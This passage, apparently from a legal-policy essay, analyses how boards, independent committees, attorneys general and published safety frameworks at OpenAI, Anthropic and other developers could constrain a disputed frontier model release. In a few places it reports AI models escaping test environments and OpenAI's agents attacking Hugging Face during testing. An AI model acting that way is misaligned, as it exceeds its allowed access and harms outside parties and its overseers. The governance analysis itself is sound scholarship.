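Boeing's second Caremark case shows how much a reporting system can protect a board. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, causing minor injuries to eight people. Workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and hadn't put them back. Zurn dismissed the resulting suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 13 August 2026.

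Since the crashes, Boeing's board had created a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and the board discussed safety at every meeting. According to Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a warning had to meet four conditions to count as a red flag:

- it made the need to act so clear that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of duty;
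- the directors actually saw it;
- it concerned misconduct similar to what later caused the harm;
- it wasn't about a routine business risk.

The board had received reports in 2022 and 2023 of continuing failures in "stamping", the process by which workers certify manufacturing steps and record the removal of parts. The problem appears closely related to the missing bolts, because the workers who removed them made no record of it. The court nevertheless found no red flag, because managers were working on the problem and telling the board about it. It warned that the plaintiffs' approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represented Boeing, welcomes this reasoning.

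*Brewer v. Turner* (2025) is more helpful to shareholders. A former lawyer at Regions Bank wrote to the board of its parent company alleging that some overdraft fees were illegal. The board looked into the allegations, but the bank kept charging the fees for about a year and a half while it looked for ways to replace the revenue. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick allowed the claim to proceed. She treated the whistleblower's letter as a red flag and held that several weaker warnings could together amount to a red flag.

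The two rulings are compatible because Boeing's directors were trying, without much success, to fix a problem, while the Regions directors had allegedly chosen to let an illegal practice continue because it made money. A monthly chart showing safeguard scores between 92% and 96% would probably count as routine reporting at an AI company. A letter stating that next week's launch will violate SB 53 is much closer to the letter in *Brewer*.

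#### Bad faith

The last premise holds only for directors who understand what they are ignoring; recklessness isn't enough. A director who honestly accepts the chief executive's argument that the test is noisy may be wrong but isn't acting in bad faith. Pierluigi Matera, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) about companies that use AI for oversight, argues that the technology doesn't raise the standard. Courts assess whether directors made a sustained, good-faith effort, not the quality of the algorithm. A court would probably treat a safeguard test the same way.

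The AI rules therefore sharpen the duty mainly where a company is about to break a clear commitment and its directors know it. They add much less where the framework is vague or the dispute is about how much risk to accept.

### Harm to outsiders

The hospitals, banks and other businesses hit by the cyberattack in the earlier example could not bring a Caremark claim. Their losses count in such a claim only if they become losses for the developer, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A catastrophe might also bankrupt the developer, and its creditors would then be paid first from anything recovered from the directors.

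No shareholder suit over the 2026 safety incidents appears to have made the news. One reason may be that OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so there was no public share price to fall and no large group of small investors seeking compensation. Investors who want fast growth may also prefer a board that takes risks.

Most plaintiffs suing over safety are outsiders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes suits by nonprofit groups, Florida and eight other states. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a derivative suit by Alphabet's shareholders, which accuses the board of ignoring warnings about the unlawful use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train AI models. Copyright claims cost the company money directly, so they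 are easier to turn into an oversight claim than a near miss in a safety test.

Meta's shareholders took an oversight claim over privacy to trial in July 2025, seeking $8 billion. It was perhaps the first Caremark trial of a public company's directors, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day, so the court did not rule on whether the directors had breached their duty.

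### Delaware, Texas and Nevada

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. SB 53 can therefore apply to a Californian laboratory whose directors answer to Delaware's courts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet are incorporated in Delaware, and Microsoft in Washington. xAI was first incorporated in Nevada and now belongs to SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

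Texas and Nevada give directors more protection. Nevada generally requires a shareholder to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Texas adopted a similar rule in 2025 for listed companies and others that opt in. It also lets those companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit, which would be a $30 billion stake in a company worth $1 trillion.

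A board that knowingly let the company break SB 53 could be liable in Delaware, Texas or Nevada. The states differ more in how they might treat a board that had no safety reporting at all. A Delaware court might infer bad faith from the lack of reporting, as in *Marchand*, while a court in Texas or Nevada could require proof of more deliberate misconduct.

Delaware also made shareholder suits harder in March 2025, partly to stop companies from leaving. The amendments had two main effects:

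- Section 144 now protects many deals between a company and its controlling shareholder if independent directors or shareholders approve them. It also strengthens the presumption that directors of listed companies are impartial. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the deal protections in February 2026, according to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*.
- Section 220 now normally limits shareholders to formal records such as minutes and papers given to the board. They can rarely obtain emails.

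A model release isn't usually a deal with the founder, so the new protection for such deals matters less here than the presumption that directors are impartial, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue without the board's agreement. The limit on records matters most. Shareholders can still base a claim on minutes that never mention safety, as they did in the Blue Bell case. But if the head of safety emailed a warning to one director and it never reached the board papers, a shareholder might not find out in time to use it.

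Delaware's courts still sometimes rule against founders. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of Cloudflare's founders, finding a reasonable chance that a special committee had acted to appease the founders (Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*). The Delaware Supreme Court has since agreed to hear an appeal.

### Public benefit corporations

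OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*.

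This status makes caution easier to defend. Directors who delay the disputed release can cite the harm an attack would do to hospitals, without having to argue that delay will eventually raise profits. But the status doesn't require them to delay. The law protects an informed, disinterested decision that balances the three interests, and a board can give considerable weight to a competitor's launch. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

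OpenAI's charter goes further by requiring directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They couldn't justify releasing at 93% by arguing that delay would cost shareholders $40 million. The clause doesn't forbid the release, however, because they could still argue that losing ground to a less careful rival would harm the mission.

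People the company harms can't enforce the balancing duty. Shareholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share in November 2026, so a group with about 24,100 shares would meet the $2 million test at that price. At an unlisted company worth $1 trillion, 2% of the stock would be worth $20 billion. Neither threshold applies to an ordinary Caremark claim.

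Delaware law doesn't treat a failure to balance these interests as disloyal unless the charter provides for it. Damages are therefore unlikely, though a court could order the board to reconsider. OpenAI has other overseers because a nonprofit foundation controls the company, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the foundation's charitable assets. The attorneys general negotiated the safety clause during OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and they have more reason to enforce it than an investor who profits from an early launch.

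### The disputed release, with and without the board

Suppose the chief executive of a Delaware developer releases the model at 93%, criminals use it in a major cyberattack, and the company loses billions of dollars in lawsuits. The directors' legal position depends on what they knew and on whether the company lowered its criterion before the release.

| | Criterion still 95%, so the release violates SB 53 | Criterion lawfully lowered to 90% first |
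|---|---|---|
| Board told of the objection | High risk for directors who knowingly allowed the violation | Low risk if they considered the objection in good faith |
| Board not told | Low risk if the board had a working reporting system, higher if it had none | The same |

If the head of safety warns the board, the wording matters. "The safeguards need more work" sounds like a routine risk. A better note would state that the model missed a binding criterion, that releasing it would therefore violate SB 53, and that the likely result is a cyberattack. The directors would then find it hard to claim they hadn't recognised a red flag. They could meet by phone the same day, question both executives and ask the general counsel whether the launch is legal.

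A careful general counsel would tell the directors not to approve a violation. But the board could avoid a violation by lowering the criterion to 90% and publishing the change, if the framework allows it. The company could then launch on schedule with the same safeguards, and the directors would have minutes showing that they considered the matter. A company that has signed the Code would also have to justify the lower criterion to the AI Office. In this version, the duty of oversight forces the chief executive to persuade the board, which is a real constraint if the outside directors are willing to refuse.

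If nobody tells the board about the test result, the directors' liability depends on the system they had set up. A board that let the chief executive decide which safety problems it heard about would look like Blue Bell's. A board with a committee that regularly reviewed test results would probably not be liable, even though it never saw this one. Companies that create the committee described in the Code will therefore usually have a good defence to a claim that they had no system.

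The chief executive is in a worse position, because knowingly releasing the model in breach of the framework and hiding the objection from the board would be strong evidence of bad faith under the McDonald's ruling. A claim of bad faith against the head of safety is weak, because that person reported the problem to a superior.

Yet keeping the directors ignorant could make it harder for shareholders to sue the chief executive. On the founder's board of seven, a shareholder would need to show that at least four directors couldn't decide impartially whether the company should sue. If the six outside directors knew nothing, they have little liability to fear, so the shareholder would have to show that at least three of them were too close to the founder. If the shareholder can't show this, the decision stays with a board that the founder can replace.

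## The independent board committee

The outside directors of the founder's company can delay a release only if they are willing to refuse one. Their willingness depends partly on what the founder can do to them and what they stand to gain from the launch. The White House Accord calls for an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee safety at each signatory, but it doesn't define "independent".

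### Three kinds of independence

A director is independent of management if they don't work for the chief executive or rely on the company for income beyond a director's fee. Independence from a controlling shareholder is harder to achieve, because a founder with most of the votes can end any director's term. A director can also have a commercial interest in a particular release, through shares that would rise in value or another business that wants to use the model.

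Suppose one of the founder's outside directors runs a bank. She has never worked for the AI company and has no close friends there. But she needs the founder's votes to stay on the board, she receives her fee in shares, and the company has promised her bank early access to the model that scored 93%. Although she is independent of management, these ties mean she is not independent of the founder or impartial about whether to release the model.

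### The rules for audit committees

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that made executives certify their accounts, also led to a precise definition of independence. Almost every company on a US stock exchange must have an audit committee, made up of independent directors, to oversee its accounts and its outside auditor. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director doesn't count as independent if, for example:

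- they worked for the company in the past three years;
- they or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of that period, apart from directors' fees;
- they work for another business whose payments to or from the company in any of those years exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

The board must also find that the director has no material relationship with the company. A stricter federal rule bars audit committee members from taking any consulting or advisory fee from the company, however small. They also can't be its "affiliates", which excludes a controlling shareholder and the executives of other companies that shareholder controls. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and it can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. A company that breaks these rules and doesn't fix the problem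 can lose its listing.

The definition is best at excluding directors with ties to management. If the director's bank has revenue of $20 billion, the 2% limit is $400 million, so the bank could pay the AI company $300 million a year and she would still pass the numerical test. The board would then decide whether the relationship was material. The exchange also wouldn't disqualify her for her shares alone, even if she held a large stake.

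The rules are weaker still for a "controlled company", such as Meta, in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. It needs an independent audit committee, but it doesn't need a majority of independent directors on its board, nor does it need independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. The founder with 55% of the votes could therefore choose the candidates for the board, as long as enough of them qualified for the audit committee.

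Numerical tests also don't measure gratitude or friendship, which courts sometimes consider. In the Blue Bell ice cream case, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the family that ran the company. The family had also helped get a college building named after him. But a court examines such ties only after something has gone wrong and a shareholder has sued.

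### What the Accord asks for

The Accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes in full. Each company should:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways;
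2. "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems;
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended;
4. designate an independent board committee to oversee the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors and evaluators, receive their reports, and ensure that the company fixes any issues they identify.

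The clause on hacking clearly stems from incidents in which AI models reached systems outside the test environment. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents with their own models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The Accord is stricter than the EU's Code about who may oversee risk. It requires the overseers to be directors who are independent in some sense, which surely excludes the chief executive. The Code accepts bodies other than a board committee and doesn't expressly bar executives from the committee.

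AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, counts 308 words in the Accord and criticizes it for using "should" throughout and setting no deadlines. But the Accord also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a signatory would find it hard to describe the four layers as only suggestions.

### Whether the committee could stop a release

Suppose the founder's company has signed the Accord and set up its committee. The head of safety reports the 93% result to the committee a week before the launch, and the committee wants a delay.

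The committee's best argument is that the Accord makes it responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any issues identified. Safeguards that don't meet the company's own criterion are such an issue, and the committee can't ensure they are fixed if the founder may release the model anyway. On this argument, the committee's duty would imply a power to delay the release.

The founder could answer that the company will fix the safeguards after the launch, since the Accord sets no deadline for fixes. The founder could also deny that there is an issue. The checking team and the outside auditor assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and a safeguard test that accurately reports 93% meets that standard. The Accord doesn't require either of them to judge whether 93% is good enough.

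Company law favours the founder here, because a committee of a Delaware board has only the powers that the board or the company's governing documents give it. A promise to the president doesn't add to those powers. The board could adopt a resolution that lets the committee block releases, which would fit the Accord well. But a board that let its committee only read reports and ask questions could also plausibly claim to have kept the promise.

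### Who judges independence

The Accord doesn't name anyone to judge whether a committee or an auditor is independent, so each company will judge for itself. At a founder-controlled company, a board that the founder can replace would decide which directors are independent of the founder.

Most of the public criticism concerns the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor might have helped design the controls it now reviews, or might agree to leave the biggest risks out of its report. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and have someone independent review the quality of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter standards would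 probably bring it business.

Her reading of the text is still correct. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also finds that the Accord neither identifies the auditors nor sets detailed standards for what they must test. But it adds, in the Accord's favour, that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete. This is a good reason to leave the tests open but not the auditors' independence, because a rule on whether auditors can also earn consulting fees from their clients wouldn't need to change with each new model. Illinois banned financial interests between developer and auditor in the same year.

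The signatories are to meet regularly to set standards that fill these gaps. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competitors run little risk by agreeing on how to define an independent auditor. An agreement to delay any model that scores below 95% would be far more useful, but also far harder to defend, because it would restrict what each company sells.

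### If a signatory does nothing

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord designates no agency to supervise compliance. President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force a few days later, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the pledge.

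The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might have a case against a signatory that ignored the Accord. US law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a broken public promise as deceptive if it was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. The agency is already investigating several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). For a first deception of this kind, however, the FTC normally obtains an order and can seek fines only if the company breaks it. Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019 followed an alleged breach of a 2012 order. The signatory would therefore probably pay nothing unless it went on to break an FTC order.

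California might be quicker, because SB 53 bans misleading statements. A large developer that falsely claimed to have an independent safety committee could owe up to $1 million. A company that neither formed a committee nor claimed to have one would be safer, though the Attorney General could argue that signing the Accord was a misleading statement if the company never intended to comply.

By early November 2026, none of the six signatories appears to have announced a new board committee, a newly hired auditor or a timetable in response to the Accord. A possible reason, according to AI Central, is that every signatory already operated all four layers. If so, the Accord committed them to nothing new. AI Central's claim is plausible for OpenAI, which has had a board safety committee since 2024, but harder to confirm for the others without a definition of "independent".

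Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favorable, calling the framework "in many ways a positive step". Even a commitment to keep existing arrangements has some value, because a company that later abolished its safety committee would have to explain why it had broken a public promise.

### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI accepted much more specific terms in October 2025, when it turned the business its nonprofit controls into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the plan in court, agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments.

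The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit, outside the business it oversees. The committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The business must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases among Delaware's conditions.

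If the disputed release happened at OpenAI, the committee could therefore stop it at 93%. Lowering the criterion to 90% first could help the chief executive under SB 53, but not against the committee, whose power doesn't depend on the criterion.

The memorandum also deals with each kind of independence, though not equally well.

- **Management.** Most directors of the business must be people who aren't employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The board of the business decides who meets this test.
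- **Control.** Only the nonprofit can appoint directors of the business. It can also remove them, though the memorandum doesn't make that power exclusive. Even if investors could vote out a cautious director, they couldn't choose the replacement. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the business but may attend all its meetings.
- **Commercial interest.** Committee members may own shares, but on safety and security they may consider only OpenAI's mission. Nobody can observe what a director is considering, so this duty is hard to police unless someone writes down the wrong reason.

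Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary contains a duty to add two independent members to the safety committee, although Delaware Public Media (2025) reported the requirement that way.

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media that she would sue if she had to. Employees and members of the public aren't parties to the memorandum, so a head of safety whose warning the committee ignored would have to persuade an attorney general to act.

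The attorneys general can protect the committee's power more easily than they can make the committee use it. A court could readily find a breach if OpenAI released a model the committee had ordered it to hold back. If the committee approved the model at 93%, the attorneys general would have to show that its members had neglected the mission, and the members could reply that they had judged the risk differently.

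| | Audit committee of a listed company | Committee under the Accord | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of independence | Exchange and federal rules, applied by the board | None | Chair can't sit on the board of the business |
| Main power | Appoints and oversees the auditor | Receives reports and ensures that the company fixes issues | Can halt a release |
| Who can enforce the terms | Stock exchange and securities regulator | Nobody directly | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |

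### How OpenAI's committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026) quotes this testimony and rates OpenAI as compliant on this point, although the group of lawyers behind the update calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

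This testimony is rare evidence of a board committee delaying frontier models. It doesn't show whether the committee constrains Sam Altman, the chief executive, because it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and whether he had wanted to release them sooner. A lack of pushback from him could mean that he respects the committee or that he agreed with it.

Not For Private Gain is more critical of the committee's independence and resources. In September 2026 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, so the other committee members were overseeing a company they helped to direct. OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and the deadline was about a month away. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, which would affect their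 independence under the New York exchange's numerical test only if the payments were large.

The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They depend on the business for information. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told them about the earlier escapes from test environments before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A power to halt releases would not have prevented that attack, since the agents were in testing. The approval right over safety and security might have covered the tests, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines it.

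### A committee the founder can replace

Even a well-drafted veto is weaker at the founder's company than at OpenAI, because the founder's company has a controlling shareholder who can replace its directors. OpenAI has no such shareholder who can replace the nonprofit's directors. Suppose the founder's board has given a committee of three outside directors the power to block releases. The committee blocks the launch at 93%, and the founder wants to launch next week.

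With 55% of the votes, the founder can remove the three directors. Delaware lets a majority shareholder do this by signing a written consent, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. At an unlisted company, the founder could do it in a day. A listed company must normally send the other shareholders an information statement at least 20 days before such a decision takes effect, so the founder would miss the launch date.

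The founder may be able to end the committee's veto without removing any of its members. The board has seven members, so the founder would have a majority of four if the three other directors who are not on the committee agreed. Unless the company's governing documents protect the committee, those four could withdraw its veto at a meeting called for the next morning, leaving its members independent but with no power over the release.

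A company could prevent this by writing the veto into its charter and requiring two-thirds of shareholder votes to change it, since the founder has only 55%. Few founders would volunteer for that, but a regulator can sometimes insist. The FTC's 2019 order required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, and only a supermajority vote can remove them. The FTC said it aimed to end Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. The order doesn't cover model releases, and the FTC could impose it only because Facebook was settling a case. It still shows that a company can limit a founder's control over one subject without taking away their votes.

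Defenders of an ordinary committee can reply that overriding it has consequences for the founder. A listed US company must report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the report must describe the disagreement and include any letter the director wrote about it. A letter stating that the founder released a model with inadequate safeguards would reach investors, journalists, regulators and the lawyers of anyone the model later harmed. The remaining directors could no longer claim ignorance, which matters for their own liability. A founder who expects these consequences may prefer to work on the safeguards for two more weeks.

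The threat of resignation works only if the founder would mind losing the director. The four business days allowed for reporting a resignation can be too long if the launch is tomorrow, and an unlisted company has no such duty to report. The founder also gets to choose the replacement. Confrontation can go badly for directors even without a controlling shareholder. When the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

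A committee that objects would be harder to replace if a regulator had to be told in advance. OpenAI must give California's Attorney General advance notice of any material change to its committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice before the nonprofit replaces the committee's members. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing them.

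## What developers wrote and what regulators have done

If the new rules only ratify what companies already did, the frameworks companies published before and after the rules should give the same people the same powers. The newer versions might cite a law or use new titles, but a chief executive who could release a model at 93% in 2025 would still be able to do so now.

### Frameworks older than the rules

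Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. GovAI also describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be in charge of applying it. SB 53, which came into force more than two years later, doesn't require such an officer.

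When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the act's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". In a later post about complying with the act, it praised the act for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". A company has little to fear from a law that requires what it already does, but it can no longer drop those practices quietly, so the law may matter later even if it changes nothing when it takes effect.

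Other developers had also specified who decides. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision on releasing a high-risk model. Under Amazon's framework, from the same month, worrying test results went to the chief security officer, a company lawyer and the senior vice president whose team had built the model. Google relied on internal councils, and Meta on senior managers. None of these four frameworks required an independent director to agree. In its framework of August 2025, xAI said it planned to assign an owner to each major risk. Mistral AI doesn't appear to have published a framework before the Code.

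### OpenAI and Anthropic before and after

OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared most closely because both have signed the Code, fall under SB 53, and published detailed frameworks a few months before the rules and again afterwards. The earlier documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The later ones are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July.

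| Company and role | Spring 2025 | Mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: owns the risk | No named owner | Two companies in the group answer for legal compliance, but no executive is named | New, for the companies |
| OpenAI: monitors | Safety Advisory Group | The same group | Unchanged |
| OpenAI: oversees | Safety and Security Committee of the board | The same committee, and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for EU purposes" | Irish board is new |
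| OpenAI: finally decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Refers back to the earlier framework | Unchanged |
| OpenAI: legal duty cited | No specific law | SB 53 and the Code | New |
| Anthropic: owns the risk | Responsible Scaling Officer | The same officer | Unchanged |
| Anthropic: monitors | The same officer, with internal reviews and a yearly outside review of procedure | The same, plus outside review of some risk reports | Outside review of risk reports is new |
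| Anthropic: oversees | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, told before the company proceeds | The same bodies, told after approval | Later notice |
| Anthropic: finally decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board and Trust must also approve in one situation | Mostly unchanged |
| Anthropic: legal duty cited | None | None, with legal requirements left to separate documents | Unchanged |

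At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who made the final decision in 2025 still make it. In response to the law, OpenAI wrote a legal document that refers to its existing decision process, while Anthropic kept its decision process in a document it calls voluntary.

### OpenAI adds an Irish board

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk, and also appoints the group's members and chair. The chief executive can decide without waiting for the group, because OpenAI rules out a "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision.

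When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document on 28 May 2026, it called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document's section on responsibility, which is less than a page long, makes OpenAI OpCo, the US operating company, responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland responsible for complying with the Code. It also refers readers to the appendix of the older framework that gives the chief executive the final decision.

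The board of OpenAI Ireland is the clearest example of a role that the new rules created. OpenAI Ireland is the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, so the AI Act's duties fall on it. Its directors exercise "systemic risk oversight", the responsibility that the Code places at the top of a company. Their own legal duties give them a reason to ask for test results, and the European Commission has identifiable people to question. In principle, the directors could refuse to offer a model in Europe while the rest of the group released it elsewhere.

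It is less clear that they would. The framework doesn't require any of these directors to be independent of OpenAI's management, or require anyone to show them results before a launch. OpenAI presumably owns the Irish company, and the owners of an Irish company can normally remove its directors. In the disputed release, OpenAI would probably make the decision in San Francisco and send the Irish board a well-organised file about it.

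The new document also contains a version of the Code's ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risks. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development, but the document doesn't name who approves it. A chief executive who accepts a 93% result under the older framework has therefore probably also satisfied the new document.

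A company could put more of this in one place, as METR's example framework does (METR, 2025). The framework draws on the Code and SB 53, and its section on decision-making includes a structured procedure for deciding whether to proceed. OpenAI's public document may be less detailed because it is only a summary for the purposes of the Code. The AI Office receives the full version and may know more about who does what.

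### What OpenAI's legal document added and left out

The law changed which risks OpenAI covers more than it changed who makes the decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies. The Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's 2026 document covers the subject again. That document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. The older framework covered thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the new one includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, as SB 53 does.

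But the section on harmful manipulation contains no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may be right about the science, but the Code calls for measurable tiers for each of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The AI Office therefore has a clear reason to ask about the omission, unless the full version addresses it.

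OpenAI's 2026 document also omits a rule that could bind a chief executive before a model is released. The older framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with "Critical" cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2026 document defines its top cyber tier almost identically but does not require a halt. Its processes also apply to models used inside the company only "in some cases".

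OpenAI designates the 2026 document as its framework under SB 53, so if it kept developing a "Critical" model without specifying safeguards, it would violate the older document but perhaps not the act. California's Attorney General could respond that OpenAI describes the two documents as working together. A court might accept that argument, but the state would have to make it before it could discuss the safeguards.

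The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would also be harder to bring now. OpenAI's older framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with high cyber capability before large-scale internal use. The 2026 document replaces such specific requirements with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. OpenAI published it less than four months after the complaint, though the company may well have been planning it already.

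### Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The officer and the chief executive together make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. The officer's duties also include approving releases. If the head of safety in the disputed release held this position, the chief executive would seem to need their agreement.

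The policy doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. The officer may also not be independent of the business. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the position to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. To qualify for the Code's safe harbour, a company with this arrangement would need another executive as its monitor, because the monitor can't be someone who runs research.

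The 2026 version also requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. The Trust is a separate body with the right to elect some of Anthropic's directors.

The disputed release shows how far this protection extends. The chief executive argues that the test is noisy and that a rival has already released a model that is no safer. At Anthropic, a decision that depended on the rival's release would need approval from the board and the Trust, while one that depended on the noise would need only the chief executive and the officer. A chief executive in a hurry would therefore emphasise the noise. Anthropic promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees,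 some of whom would notice if the rival's release was the real reason.

In another respect, the board's position has become weaker. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer had to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to proceed "before moving forward". They now have to do so "promptly" after approving the report. In a launch week, the board could now hear about the decision too late to stop it.

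Anthropic cited no law for any of these changes. It still calls the policy voluntary and uses its separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. SB 53 therefore does not clearly support the officer's say over releases unless the compliance framework also gives the officer that role.

Nathan Calvin of Encode criticises this arrangement. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin charges that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on using models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its model Mythos.

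Both views may be right. A company that keeps its promises separate from its legal duties can promise more, because a mistake won't lead to a lawsuit. It can also withdraw its promises more easily, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A head of safety who wants to rely on the more demanding document can appeal to colleagues and the press, but probably not to the Attorney General.

### Cause and timing

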